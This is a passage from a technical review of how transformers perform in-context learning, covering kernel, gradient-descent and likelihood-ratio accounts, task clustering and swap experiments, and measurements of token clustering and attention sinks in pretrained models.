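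The solution can also disappear as training continues. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues added a feed-forward network and drew all training prompts from just 16 sets of class directions. Accuracy on new sets rose, then declined as the model began to memorise the 16 sets. The weights resembled the kernel step when accuracy peaked, but no longer did by the end of training.

### Further steps use errors instead of labels

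From the second step on, gradient descent uses what earlier steps failed to explain. Suppose two identical demonstrations lie at −1 on a line, both with label +1, and a third lies at +1 with label −1. The test input is at 0, equally far from all three. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 and η = 0.5, the steps are:

| Step | Error on each copy | Error on the third demonstration | Prediction at 0 |
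|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.07 | −0.64 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.33 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.02 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kernel regression predicts 0.33 because two of the three equally weighted labels are positive. The first gradient step gives nearly the same prediction, but it also fits most of the duplicated label, so later steps mainly correct the error on the third demonstration. In the limit of many steps, the duplicate has no effect.

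Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, constructed transformers that take one such step per layer. They also proved a link to statistical inference. Suppose that the labels come from a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any two inputs have covariance $k$. If attention uses the same kernel, the prediction approaches

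$$k_x^{\top} K^{-1} y$$

as layers are added, where $K$ contains the similarities between demonstrations and $k_x$ their similarities to the test input. This is the best possible prediction under squared error. It is still a weighted sum of labels, but each weight now depends on how the demonstrations resemble one another, and weights can be negative.

Cheng and colleagues tested models on labels generated with an exponential kernel. Three-layer softmax models did better than three-layer models with the matching exponential attention once the prompt had at least six demonstrations. This advantage shrank as layers were added, and with five layers and six demonstrations the exponential models did better. Cheng and colleagues suspect that softmax makes faster progress per layer but uses the data less efficiently.

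Larger transformers trained on regression do not clearly follow this pattern. A standard numerical algorithm should keep working when the labels come from a new distribution. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), a 12-layer transformer trained on problems with 20 equations and five unknowns failed this test, which gradient descent passed. *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion using inputs outside the training distribution. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a small transformer that relies mainly on layer normalisation to compute the least-squares answer directly, without gradient steps.

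The linear-attention models of von Oswald and colleagues did generalise like gradient descent. The difference may come from the architecture, because a linear attention layer, unlike a full transformer, has few other ways to solve the task.

### The likelihood ratio as the best rule

For classification, the statistical account has an exact target, the likelihood ratio. This is the probability density of the test input under one class divided by its density under the other. If the two classes are equally common, the best decision depends only on this ratio. A model that reaches the best accuracy must rank test inputs in the same order as the ratio does, but many different calculations could produce that order.

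Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, give a case where the calculation is again a vote. They trained one layer of linear attention on prompts with two normally distributed classes that share a covariance matrix Λ. With labels of ±1 and long training prompts, the layer assigns class +1 the probability

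$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,x_i^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}x\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Each label counts in proportion to the similarity $x_i^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}x$. As the prompt grows, $\frac{2}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$ approaches the difference between the class means, and the output approaches the true probability. Similarity voting and likelihood-ratio inference are then the same calculation. The result requires the two class means to be equally far from the origin, as measured by $\Lambda^{-1}$, so that no threshold has to be estimated.

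*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, as the number of demonstrations grows, a sufficiently deep linear transformer can reach the lowest possible error even on deliberately perturbed inputs.

### Two tasks designed to separate inference from similarity

Chaudhry and Gadkari (*Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, 2026) tried to distinguish between the accounts using tasks that simple similarity should not solve. Their two-layer transformers had four attention heads per layer and feed-forward networks. Each prompt contained 32 demonstrations in 16 dimensions, with each input and its label already combined in one token.

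In the shifted-mean task, the classes have means $k + \mu$ and $k - \mu$ and variance 1 in every direction. The direction μ has length 1, and the shift $k$ is much larger, typically about 12 units long. Both change from prompt to prompt. In the variance task, both classes are centred at zero but have different standard deviations, $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$. The logarithms of the likelihood ratios are

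$$2\mu^{\top}(x - k) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 16\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1} + \frac{\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_0^2}{2\,\sigma_0^2\,\sigma_1^2}\,\|x\|^2$$

The first requires the model to subtract the shift, and the second to measure the length of the input.

| Task | Transformer | Optimal rule with known parameters | Agreement with the log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted mean | 78.3% | 84.6% | Linear correlation 0.86 |
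| Variance | 83.0% | 84.0% | Rank correlation 0.98 |

Chaudhry and Gadkari attribute the gap in the shifted-mean task to an approximation inside the model. A simpler explanation is that the optimal rule knows μ and $k$, while the transformer has to estimate them. With 16 demonstrations per class, the estimated difference between the means has a squared length of about 6, of which 4 comes from the true difference and 2 from noise. A rule that chooses the nearer estimated mean is then right with a probability of about

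$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{6 \times 33/32}}\right) \approx 79\%$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the factor 33/32 accounts for error in the estimated midpoint. The scores of this rule would have a correlation of about 0.88 with the true log-likelihood ratio. The transformer therefore does almost as well as a sensible estimate from 32 demonstrations. In the variance task each standard deviation can be estimated from about 256 numbers, which explains why the gap there is so small.

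A test with larger shifts provides evidence against exact inference. When the typical shift was three times as large as in training, accuracy fell to 64.7%. A rule based on estimated means would stay at 79%, because shifting all inputs by the same amount does not affect it. The model had evidently learned to correct for shifts of the size used in training, but had not learned the general rule.

### Which kernel the study rules out

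Chaudhry and Gadkari also compared the transformer with kernel regression and found a correlation of only about 0.33. They conclude that the model is not merely averaging labels by similarity. According to their appendix, the comparison used the weights

$$\frac{e^{\langle x, x_i\rangle}}{\sum_j e^{\langle x, x_j\rangle}}$$

on the raw inputs. They fitted no width and did not centre the inputs.

This formula is a poor representative of kernel regression. An input in the shifted-mean task has a typical length of about 13, so its dot products with the demonstrations also vary by about 13. The largest dot product is often several units above the rest, which gives one demonstration nearly all the weight, and the formula then simply copies its label. That demonstration may not be the nearest one, because dot products are larger for inputs that lie far out in the direction of the shift.

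Using distances would avoid this problem because a common shift cancels out. A rough calculation suggests that kernel regression on distances, with the best kernel width, would reach about 72%, well below the transformer's 78.3%. The study's narrower conclusion, that the model does more than average labels by weighting them by the similarity of their raw inputs, therefore probably holds.

A layered kernel is a different matter. Suppose the first layer subtracts the mean $m$ of the demonstrations from every input, and the second layer takes a vote:

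$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\langle x_i - m,\; x - m\rangle$$

With labels of ±1, this is proportional to the estimated difference between the class means, multiplied by $x - m$. It therefore estimates $2\mu^{\top}(x - k)$ up to scale, and it also reaches about 79%. The formula is a similarity-weighted vote, a gradient step from zero on centred inputs, and an approximate likelihood ratio. The shifted-mean results do not rule it out. Chaudhry and Gadkari themselves suggest that the first-layer heads act as a "voting ensemble" in this task.

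The variance task is harder for the similarity account to explain. Both classes have the same mean, so dot products don't distinguish them on average, and distances are misleading. If the standard deviations are 1 and 2, a test input from the narrow class has an average squared distance of 32 to examples of its own class and 80 to examples of the other. For a test input from the wide class, the averages are 128 and 80. The narrow class is closer in both cases, so nearest-neighbour prediction would nearly always choose it.

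To succeed, the transformer has to compute something like the length of each input. Its feed-forward networks can do this, and a vote among demonstrations of similar length would then solve the task. The study found that information about the correct answer can be read out only at the end of the network in this task, but after the first layers in the shifted-mean task. This is consistent with the model first building a new feature, but it doesn't show whether the model then compares that feature with individual demonstrations or with an estimated threshold. Chaudhry and Gadkari acknowledge that their evidence about the mechanism is correlational.

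### Why shuffled labels do not exclude clustering

When Chaudhry and Gadkari shuffled the labels in the shifted-mean task, accuracy fell to 49.6%, and they took this to rule out unsupervised clustering. But shuffling removes the connection between inputs and labels that every method needs. Even a model that separated the two groups perfectly could not match them to the class labels, and the likelihood-ratio rule would also score 50% for the same reason.

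The result therefore rules out only a model that needs no labels, which nobody proposes for this task. A model could still cluster the inputs and use the labels to name the clusters. The researchers also trained this version on shuffled labels from the start, so it never had a task to learn, and its training accuracy was 49.8%.

In another ablation, Chaudhry and Gadkari froze the query and key matrices at random values, and accuracy was again 49.6%. They infer that the model needs to learn its own similarity measure. An account based on a learned kernel predicts this.

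Neither failure is strong evidence, however, because other variants failed on tasks that were certainly solvable. With 20% of the labels in the prompt flipped, the model reached only 53% accuracy, although classifying by estimated class means would still give about 73%. With inputs and labels as separate tokens, it scored 49%. In this set-up, chance accuracy may mean only that 20 epochs of training were too few.

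### Experiments that would separate the accounts

Accuracy on ordinary prompts cannot settle the matter when the accounts recommend nearly the same answers. A better experiment would first fit the strongest version of each, including a learned kernel on centred or transformed inputs, and then change the prompt so that their predictions differ:

| Change to the prompt | Kernel regression on distances | Kernel gradient descent, many steps | Likelihood ratio from class means |
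|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one demonstration | Its label counts twice | No effect in the limit | The class mean moves towards it |
| Move one demonstration very far away | Its label stops counting | Its label stops counting | The class mean follows it |
| Add inputs without labels | No effect | No effect | No effect, unless the model also infers the missing labels |

In a version of the last test, Lutz and colleagues added unlabelled points, and accuracy rose. This result counts against kernel regression and gradient descent with a fixed kernel. It does not rule out GD++, which uses all inputs, labelled or not, to transform the features.

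The accounts also predict different hidden states. Under gradient descent, the label stored with each demonstration shrinks from layer to layer until only the unexplained error remains. In one-step kernel regression the label stays the same, and in the label-aware update it grows, given the positive step sizes used in Lutz and colleagues' simulations. To test these predictions, a researcher could measure the stored labels in a middle layer, replace them with the values each account predicts, and see which replacement leaves the model's answers unchanged.

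## Experiments on whether hidden states group prompts by task

Task clustering concerns similarities between separate prompts, whereas kernel regression, gradient descent and the likelihood ratio describe how a model uses the demonstrations within one prompt. Several research groups have found task clusters in small trained models. Some have also moved hidden states from one prompt to another to test whether the model's answers depend on them.

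### Tasks defined by an instruction

Wu and Varshney (2024), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, trained a transformer to follow synthetic instructions. A natural-language counterpart would be "given a location, state its continent", followed by the input "New York City" and the output "North America". In the synthetic version, arbitrary symbols replace the words. There are 50 tasks, each a list of five input symbols with their output symbols. Each task has between one and six patterns that generate its instructions. Many tasks share inputs but require different outputs, so the model can't answer without using the instruction. (The paper appeared in the Findings of NAACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference.)

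The model had six layers and 23 million parameters. Its training data included every input with its output but only some of the instructions, so the experiment tested whether the model could recognise a known task from a new instruction. The prompts contained no demonstrations, which makes this an experiment on instruction following. It is relevant to in-context learning only because both require a model to identify a task from the text before the input.

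Wu and Varshney collected the hidden state of the input symbol, from which the model predicts the output, and ran k-means on these states. Neither the model nor k-means had access to the task labels. The clusters matched the tasks more closely as training went on, and more closely in later layers than in earlier ones. Late in training, the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement, exceeded 0.9 on the training prompts. The input embeddings, which served as a baseline, hardly changed. Models with hidden states of 32 and 2,048 entries, instead of 768, showed similar trends.

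Prompts for the same task might cluster only because their instructions look alike. To test this, Wu and Varshney replaced one symbol in some training instructions and assigned the altered instructions to a new task, much like changing "return the initial letter" to "return the secondary letter". Some of the new tasks had the same inputs as the old one but different outputs. A model that grouped prompts by wording would put an altered instruction next to its original. Wu and Varshney conclude that the model mostly put them in different clusters, because the score above 0.9 comes from a set with both original and altered instructions. They give no separate score for the altered instructions. The model had also seen these instructions in training, so it may have learned them as exceptions.

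The scores may also be somewhat inflated, because Wu and Varshney first reduced the hidden states to three dimensions with t-SNE where this improved the result. t-SNE keeps close neighbours together and can make groups look more distinct than they are.

Wu and Varshney also predicted the output for each prompt with a new instruction from its nearest neighbours, the training prompts with the closest hidden states. As the clusters improved during training, a larger share of these neighbours had the same task, and the predictions became more accurate. A correct prediction requires neighbours that match in input as well as task, and k-means did find smaller groups that matched in both within the task clusters. These results show that a hidden state's position is enough to determine the answer. The researchers did the search themselves, using stored states from other prompts, so the test doesn't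 show that the model itself compares prompts.

The model's own accuracy stayed near zero for the first few epochs, although the training loss was already falling, and then rose abruptly. Wu and Varshney suspect that the model first learns to tell the tasks apart and only then learns to solve them. In line with this, a model first trained to name each instruction's task later learned to solve the tasks faster and reached higher accuracy. But the task names gave that model information the others never received.

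### The scores of pretrained models

Wu and Varshney repeated the analysis on five pretrained language models. They took 16 natural-language tasks, such as translating a French word or naming a country's capital, and had ChatGPT rephrase each instruction in 50 ways. They counted all tasks within each of three categories (translation, linguistic and knowledge) as the same task.

| Model | F1, three categories | Adjusted Rand index, three categories | F1, individual tasks |
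|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.959 | 0.872 | 0.571 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.953 | 0.855 | 0.546 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.887 | 0.697 | 0.652 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Instruct | 0.917 | 0.756 | 0.563 |
| Instruct-GPT-J-6B | 0.907 | 0.749 | 0.471 |

The F1 score combines precision, the share of a cluster's prompts that belong to its task, with recall, the share of that task's prompts that are in the cluster. Suppose ten prompts ask for a translation and ten for an antonym, and each of two clusters contains nine prompts of one kind and one of the other. Precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.9. The adjusted Rand index instead measures how often the clusters match the true tasks on whether two prompts belong together. It also subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so a random grouping scores about 0. In the example, it is 0.62. The two scores for GPT-J are therefore compatible, and both indicate that a noticeable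 minority of prompts are in the wrong cluster.

The high scores apply only to the three broad categories. For the 16 individual tasks, F1 was between 0.47 and 0.65.

The input words may also explain part of the result. A country's name suggests a knowledge task and a French word suggests a translation, so hidden states could differ by category even if the model ignored the instruction. The synthetic tasks avoided this problem by sharing inputs. For the pretrained models, Wu and Varshney report only the layer with the best F1 score, so there is no baseline for how well the input words alone separate the categories. The input words can't explain the whole result, since English words occur in both translation and linguistic tasks, but these measurements are still much weaker evidence of task clustering than the synthetic experiment.

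### Is clustering an objective of the forward pass?

Wu and Varshney (2023) had earlier proposed a reason for such clusters in *A Meta-Learning Perspective on Transformers for Causal Language Modeling*. They argue that as a transformer processes a prompt, its layers carry out an optimisation that clusters hidden states and improves next-token prediction.

The argument starts with the output layer, a matrix $W$ that converts the final hidden state $z$ into a score for each possible next token. Training changes $W$ in many small steps. If $W$ starts near zero, it is approximately the sum of these steps, and the scores are

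$$Wz \approx \sum_{t} \eta_t\,(y_t - s_t)\,\langle z_t, z\rangle$$

Here $z_t$ is the hidden state of training example $t$, $y_t$ marks its correct next token, $s_t$ contains the model's predicted probabilities at the time, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. This is the same rearrangement that turns gradient descent into a vote by similarity, but the votes come from training examples instead of demonstrations in the prompt. The correct token gets a high score if $z$ resembles the states of training examples with the same next token, so the output layer benefits when those states form a cluster.

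Wu and Varshney expand the attention and feed-forward layers in the same way. In this expansion, each layer adds a weighted sum of gradients from training to the hidden state, with more weight on examples that resemble the current input. They suggest that this sum approximates the gradient for the current input, and that each layer therefore moves the state towards a cluster of examples with the same answer.

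This interpretation of the formula is a hypothesis. The gradients are multiplied by matrices that may change their direction, and the derivation does not show that the sum lowers the loss for a new input. The assumption about starting weights is also doubtful. Wu and Varshney point out that large models start with small entries in their weight matrices, but together these entries have a considerable effect, because standard methods choose their size so that each matrix roughly preserves a vector's length.

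The experiments partly support the clustering account. In a six-layer model trained on text from ten synthetic patterns, clusters became clearer from layer to layer. When Wu and Varshney applied the output layer to the hidden states of earlier layers, the prediction error fell with depth. The ten training examples with the largest weights in the expansion shared the current input's pattern more often than the 10% expected by chance. But the hidden states clustered most clearly by pattern and next token together, whereas the derivation predicts clusters by next token alone.

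For GPT-2 and two LLaMA models, the main evidence is that the error falls. Wu and Varshney excluded cases with a very high final error, and they did not measure clustering in this test. Any network that builds up its answer gradually would also show a falling error, even if it clustered nothing. In the sphere model, mathematicians can write down an energy and prove that every step raises it. Wu and Varshney specify no comparable clustering objective, so their proposal remains a plausible interpretation.

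### Clusters that tighten with more demonstrations

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, studied prompts without instructions, such as "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," which a model should continue with "Greece". The model has to infer from context that the task is to name countries rather than, for example, years of construction.

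Vasudeva and colleagues first trained a two-layer transformer on facts about 256 synthetic subjects, each with eight types of attribute. In this training text, filler words indicated which type of attribute would follow. The model learned the facts but had near-zero accuracy on lists of examples without filler. They then fine-tuned it on half of the subjects, using sequences in which it had to infer the attribute type from the other examples. Afterwards, it also answered correctly for the other half of the subjects.

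They compared the second layer's attention outputs at the last token. That token is a subject such as "Parthenon", which can occur with every attribute type, so it doesn't identify the task on its own. As the number of demonstrations grew, the outputs became more similar for prompts about the same attribute type and less similar for prompts about different types. Accuracy also rose, and both trends eventually levelled off.

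A related experiment helps to explain why more context tightens the clusters. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to continue sequences of ten possible states. Each sequence came from one of $K$ Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. A task here means predicting one particular chain. When $K$ was small, the model learned to recognise which chain had produced the sequence. Its second attention layer calculated approximately

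$$\varphi = \frac{\lambda(s_0, s_1) + \lambda(s_1, s_2) + \dots + \lambda(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}$$

where $\lambda$ is a vector that the first layer assigns to each pair of neighbouring states. In long sequences from the same chain, each pair occurs about equally often, so the averages are nearly the same. Their variance around the chain's typical value falls roughly like $1/n$. After 256 steps, an average is therefore about eight times closer to that value than after four. Clusters appear because the model averages similar evidence in each prompt.

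Attention alone cannot produce these averages, because $\lambda$ must be nonlinear. The sequences 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1, 1, 2, 2, each repeated many times, contain equal numbers of both states and differ only in which state follows which. If $\lambda$ just added a vector for the first state in each consecutive pair to a vector for the second, the two sequences would have the same average. The feed-forward network in the first layer provides the nonlinearity, which the models without such networks cannot reproduce.

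With little context, a hidden state lies between the clusters. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained models on three tasks at a time, such as predicting the rolls of three different biased dice. They defined a task vector as the direction from the overall average state to the average state for that task. Apart from a part that depends on the current token, each state was close to a weighted average of the three task vectors, and the weights followed the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the tasks. If the rolls so far make one die 70% likely and the others 20% and 10%, the state lies closest to the first die's task vector. It reaches that vector only when the evidence is clear. K-means misses this uncertainty because it assigns each state to a single cluster.

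### Swapping the task between prompts

Clustering and accuracy could rise together because training improves both, even if the prediction depends on some other part of the hidden states. A swap tests this by changing the task information and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged.

Gibson and colleagues did this with a model trained on 128 chains. They recorded the output $\varphi$ of the second attention layer for sequences from one chain and inserted it while the model processed sequences from another. Suppose that chain A usually moves from state 1 to state 2 and from state 4 to state 5, while chain B usually moves from state 4 to state 6. The researchers take $\varphi$ from an A sequence that ends in state 1 and insert it into a B sequence that ends in state 4. There are three possible results:

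- If the model ignores $\varphi$, it still predicts state 6.
- If $\varphi$ contains the finished answer for the A sequence, the model predicts state 2.
- If $\varphi$ contains only the task, the model applies A's rule to the current state and predicts state 5.

The results matched the third case. The model's predictions resembled those of an ideal predictor that identifies the chain from one sequence and takes the current state from the other. The swap therefore shows, as a cluster plot could not, that later layers use the task information in $\varphi$ and combine it with an input that $\varphi$ does not determine.

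The swap replaces the whole attention output, so it does not by itself show that belonging to a cluster matters. Other experiments come closer to showing this by inserting a cluster's average, which removes the details of individual prompts. Vasudeva and colleagues gradually mixed the average state of another attribute type into a prompt, and the output shifted towards that type. When the clusters were less distinct, the shift required a larger share of the other type's average.

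In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) followed the effect through training. Their 12-layer model learned four families of regression problems, each using a different set of four of the 16 input coordinates. At an intermediate stage, one family had its own cluster and the other three shared one. Inserting another family's average hidden state greatly increased the error if the two families were in different clusters, but had little effect if they were in the same one. By the end of training, each family had its own cluster, and inserting any other family's average greatly increased the error.

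Yan and colleagues also moved hidden states to random points within the triangle of task vectors. The predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of the three tasks. For Markov chains, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions and that mixture fell from 0.23 to 0.06. When they assigned the corners to the wrong tasks, the divergence was between 0.14 and 0.20. The predictions therefore depend on where the state lies within the triangle, not just on the plane it lies in.

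### Are the clusters a by-product?

A model that solves several tasks must separate them to some extent. The output layer gives the same prediction for identical hidden states, so if two tasks require different answers to the same input, their final states must differ. But prompts with the same task and different inputs need not lie close together. As Wu and Varshney point out, the states for a task could be scattered, with later layers still able to recognise them. Clusters may therefore reveal more about how a model works than the fact that it solves the tasks.

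Some models solve several tasks without separating them. In another experiment, Han and colleagues trained a transformer on a mixture of ordinary linear, sparse linear and leaky ReLU regression (a version with a bend in the function). The model learned all three tasks, yet their hidden states overlapped heavily. Removing attention heads one at a time indicated that the tasks shared many heads. Han and colleagues suggest that a single procedure solves all three, so the model does not need to identify the task.

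When Gibson and colleagues trained on more than about 94 chains, their model developed another alternative, an induction head, which copies what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. It does not need to identify the chain, so it also works for chains the model has never seen. With up to an estimated 7,000 chains, longer training eventually replaced this solution with task recognition. Task clusters are therefore typical of one solution, and the number of training tasks affects which solution a model learns.

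A model can also contain task information that has little direct effect. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) could identify the task from hidden states throughout the prompts of Gemma 3 models. They then inserted these states into prompts without demonstrations. The model performed the task mainly when the inserted state came from the colon just before the answer, and they call the more widespread task information "inert". That word may be too strong, because a state that can't transfer the task by itself might still contribute through attention in the original prompt. But the result shows that identifying a task from a hidden state doesn't establish what that state does.

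The objection that the clusters are a by-product is therefore reasonable where the only evidence is cluster scores, as with LLaMA and GPT-J, but it fails for the small models in which swaps changed the answers as predicted.

The clusters mainly explain how a model recognises tasks it saw in training. Yan and colleagues trained models on three common tasks and many rare ones, then subtracted selected directions from the hidden states. The table shows what share of the benefit from context the models lost as a result. Values above 100% mean that the models did worse than without context.

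| Sequences | Common tasks, without task-vector directions | New tasks, without task-vector directions | Common tasks, without other selected directions | New tasks, without other selected directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

For new tasks, the models relied on directions nearly at right angles to the task vectors. These directions encoded statistics of the current prompt, such as how often each number appeared. Brown and colleagues left open whether in-context learning recognises familiar tasks or learns new ones. These small models did both, and only recognition depended on the task vectors.

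## Measurements of token clustering in pretrained models

Task clusters form across prompts, but the proofs about repeated attention concern the tokens within a single prompt. In these proofs, the tokens gather first in several long-lived groups (metastable states) and eventually at one point. This may not happen in pretrained models, which lack many of the proofs' simplifications, so researchers have measured how similar a prompt's tokens become from layer to layer.

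### The ALBERT histograms

Geshkovski and colleagues support their theory with measurements on ALBERT XLarge v2, a 24-layer language model. They gave it one paragraph from a random Wikipedia entry and computed the dot products between all pairs of tokens. More of the dot products approached 1 as depth increased, up to the last layer, and still more did when they ran the model for 48 layers. Rigollet reprints the histograms for layers 0, 5, 30 and 48 as evidence that tokens cluster in trained models, although the model normally has no layers 30 or 48.

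ALBERT is the most favourable case for the theory because it reuses one layer's weights throughout, as most of the proofs assume, and it has no causal mask. Every layer applies the same rule of attraction, and researchers can repeat the layer any number of times to approach the long-run limit. In a GPT model, each layer has its own weights, so the next layer may pull the tokens in a different direction.

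The histograms do not show how many clusters there are. Two clusters of equal size put about half of all pairs near 1, but so does a single cluster of 71% of the tokens, with the rest scattered.

Token groups may also reflect position in the text. *Fractional neural attention for efficient multiscale sequence processing* (2025) plots the tokens of one sentence along their three main directions of variation in three pretrained models. BERT's tokens formed clusters, ALBERT's formed a circle, and GPT-2's formed a spiral. Earlier research has linked such circles and spirals to token position.

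### Trained weights against random weights

A forum post from July 2026 describes a broader comparison of four sizes of GPT-2, two of ALBERT and two of BERT on nine prompts, most 300 to 512 tokens long. For GPT-2 Large and ALBERT Base, the experimenters also made versions with random weights of the same overall size as the trained ones.

With random weights, the tokens quickly became alike. In GPT-2 Large, most pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 by the fifth layer, and in ALBERT Base the tokens eventually occupied fewer than two dimensions. In the trained GPT-2 Large, tokens stayed much further apart, and nearly all pairs above 0.9 belonged to the same small cluster. Tokens in the trained ALBERT Base also stayed apart through its usual 12 layers. They collapsed only when the experimenters kept applying the layer, at about the twentieth repetition.

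To count clusters, the experimenters used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and leaves isolated points unassigned. It found about 50 clusters in each trained model, which together contained roughly half the tokens. The random versions had fewer and tighter clusters, but these contained a similar share of the tokens. Training therefore seems to affect the number and tightness of the clusters more than the share of tokens in them.

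The count of 50 clusters is weak evidence, because the experimenters let HDBSCAN accept two tokens as a cluster. With this setting, it can find clusters even among unstructured points, and running it on such points would show how many to expect by chance. The counts may also be similar across models because the prompts were of similar length. If 50 clusters contain half of 500 tokens, each has about five members, and only 0.4% of all token pairs share a cluster. Such clusters would barely show in a histogram like ALBERT's.

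The contrast between trained and random weights is more convincing, since it also appears in the cosines, which do not depend on HDBSCAN. The researchers conclude that the architecture causes tokens to collapse and that training changes the weights to counteract this. But the random models also spread their attention more evenly over the prompt, which corresponds to a small β, and in the equal-angle model tokens collapse much sooner when β is small. Training might therefore delay collapse just by sharpening attention.

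*Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the limit of many layers, random value matrices, like those of a model before training, prevent the collapse to a single cluster that models with fixed weights predict. With two tokens, the tokens can even be attracted to opposite positions. This fits the forum comparison, in which the random GPT-2 Large nearly collapsed, while the random ALBERT, which repeats the same matrices in every layer, collapsed completely.

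### The first token in larger models

In larger language models, many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token of the prompt, called an attention sink, even when it carries little meaning. *OrthoRank* (Shin, Oh and Oh, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) measured how the sink token's hidden state relates to those of the other tokens in models including Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B.

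The first token's direction hardly changes after the layer where the sink appears (the fourth in Llama and the second in Mistral). The other tokens start out far from that direction, but their cosine similarity with it tends to rise with depth. This resembles the theorem that all tokens converge to the first one under a causal mask and with V equal to the identity. However, Shin and colleagues found no consistent trend in the similarity among the other tokens.

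The two findings are compatible. If two tokens both have cosine similarity $c$ with the first token, their cosine similarity with each other can be as low as $2c^2 - 1$. For $c = 0.5$ this is −0.5, so the two tokens can be 120° apart. They are guaranteed to be less than a right angle apart only when $c$ is above about 0.71. Tokens that move towards a common direction therefore have not collapsed until they are quite close to it.

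Shin and colleagues also tested whether a token's angle to the sink matters for prediction by updating only a third of the tokens in one layer at a time. In almost every layer after the sink appeared, updating the tokens closest to a right angle with the sink gave better predictions than updating the most aligned ones. Tokens that have already aligned with the sink seem to need less further processing.

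The first token can also distort measurements of how many directions the hidden states spread across, because its vector may be 1,000 or more times as long as the others. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens whose vectors are all at right angles to one another. The first has length 1,000 and the rest have length 1. The first vector's squared length is 1,000,000, and the others' squared lengths add up to 999, so 99.9% of the total lies in one direction. The hidden states then look almost one-dimensional, even though every vector points in a different direction.

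Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, showed that the entropy of the hidden states drops sharply in the middle layers of models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, which means that a few directions dominate. In Llama 3 8B, they removed what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the first token, which kept that token's vector at an ordinary length. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared.

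*ShiftRAG* (2026) reports that tokens become more aligned in the late layers of Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The covariance between tokens generally rises with depth, and the effective rank falls or stays low. But vector length also affects both measures. A single very long vector can lower the effective rank, and covariance can rise because the vectors grow longer, as they do in Pre-LN models. Cosine similarities between tokens, computed without the first token, would be better evidence of alignment.

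Attention sinks may also be one way trained models avoid collapse. According to Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, the first token's value vector is close to zero, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the other tokens. They argue that models mix information broadly in the early layers and then use the sink to stop mixing. In the sphere model, a token can stay in place only by attending mostly to itself.

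Intrinsic dimension estimates how many directions the tokens vary in locally. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, calculated it for 2,244 prompts of 1,024 tokens in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B. It peaked in the early to middle layers and then declined, and shuffling the tokens raised the peak. Their main estimate uses ratios of distances between neighbours, so it would stay the same if all distances shrank by the same factor. The decline is therefore not evidence of collapse.

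### A theory of escape from clustering

Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, propose a theory of how trained models could cluster tokens and still give varied outputs. In it, tokens gather in the early layers, stay clustered through the middle layers and can separate again shortly before the output.

Their model has infinitely many tokens on a sphere, random noise and attention without the softmax denominator. The attention weights are fixed, and only the feed-forward networks learn. Training minimises

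$$J(W) = \ell(\mu_T) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\int_0^T \|W_t\|^2\,dt$$

where $\mu_T$ is the distribution of the tokens after the last layer, $\ell$ is the loss and $W_t$ contains the feed-forward weights at depth $t$. The second term penalises large weights, much as weight decay does in ordinary training.

The penalty explains the timing. If a feed-forward network pushes the tokens apart early, attention pulls them together again before they reach the output, so the push costs weight and achieves little. A push in the last few layers still has its effect at the output. Isobe and colleagues prove that even one step of gradient descent, starting from clustered tokens and zero feed-forward weights, can produce such a late push. For fully optimised weights, they prove that

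$$\Delta(t) \le C\left(e^{-at} + e^{-a(T-t)}\right)$$

where Δ is the difference in energy between the tokens' current arrangement and the most clustered one, and $C$ and $a$ are positive constants. With $T = 80$ and $a = 0.2$, for example, the bound is $0.0007\,C$ halfway through and $0.14\,C$ ten units before the end. Adding layers lengthens the clustered phase but not the phases at either end. The theorem assumes that the tokens start with some bias towards a cluster and that the loss is not too large relative to the weight penalty.

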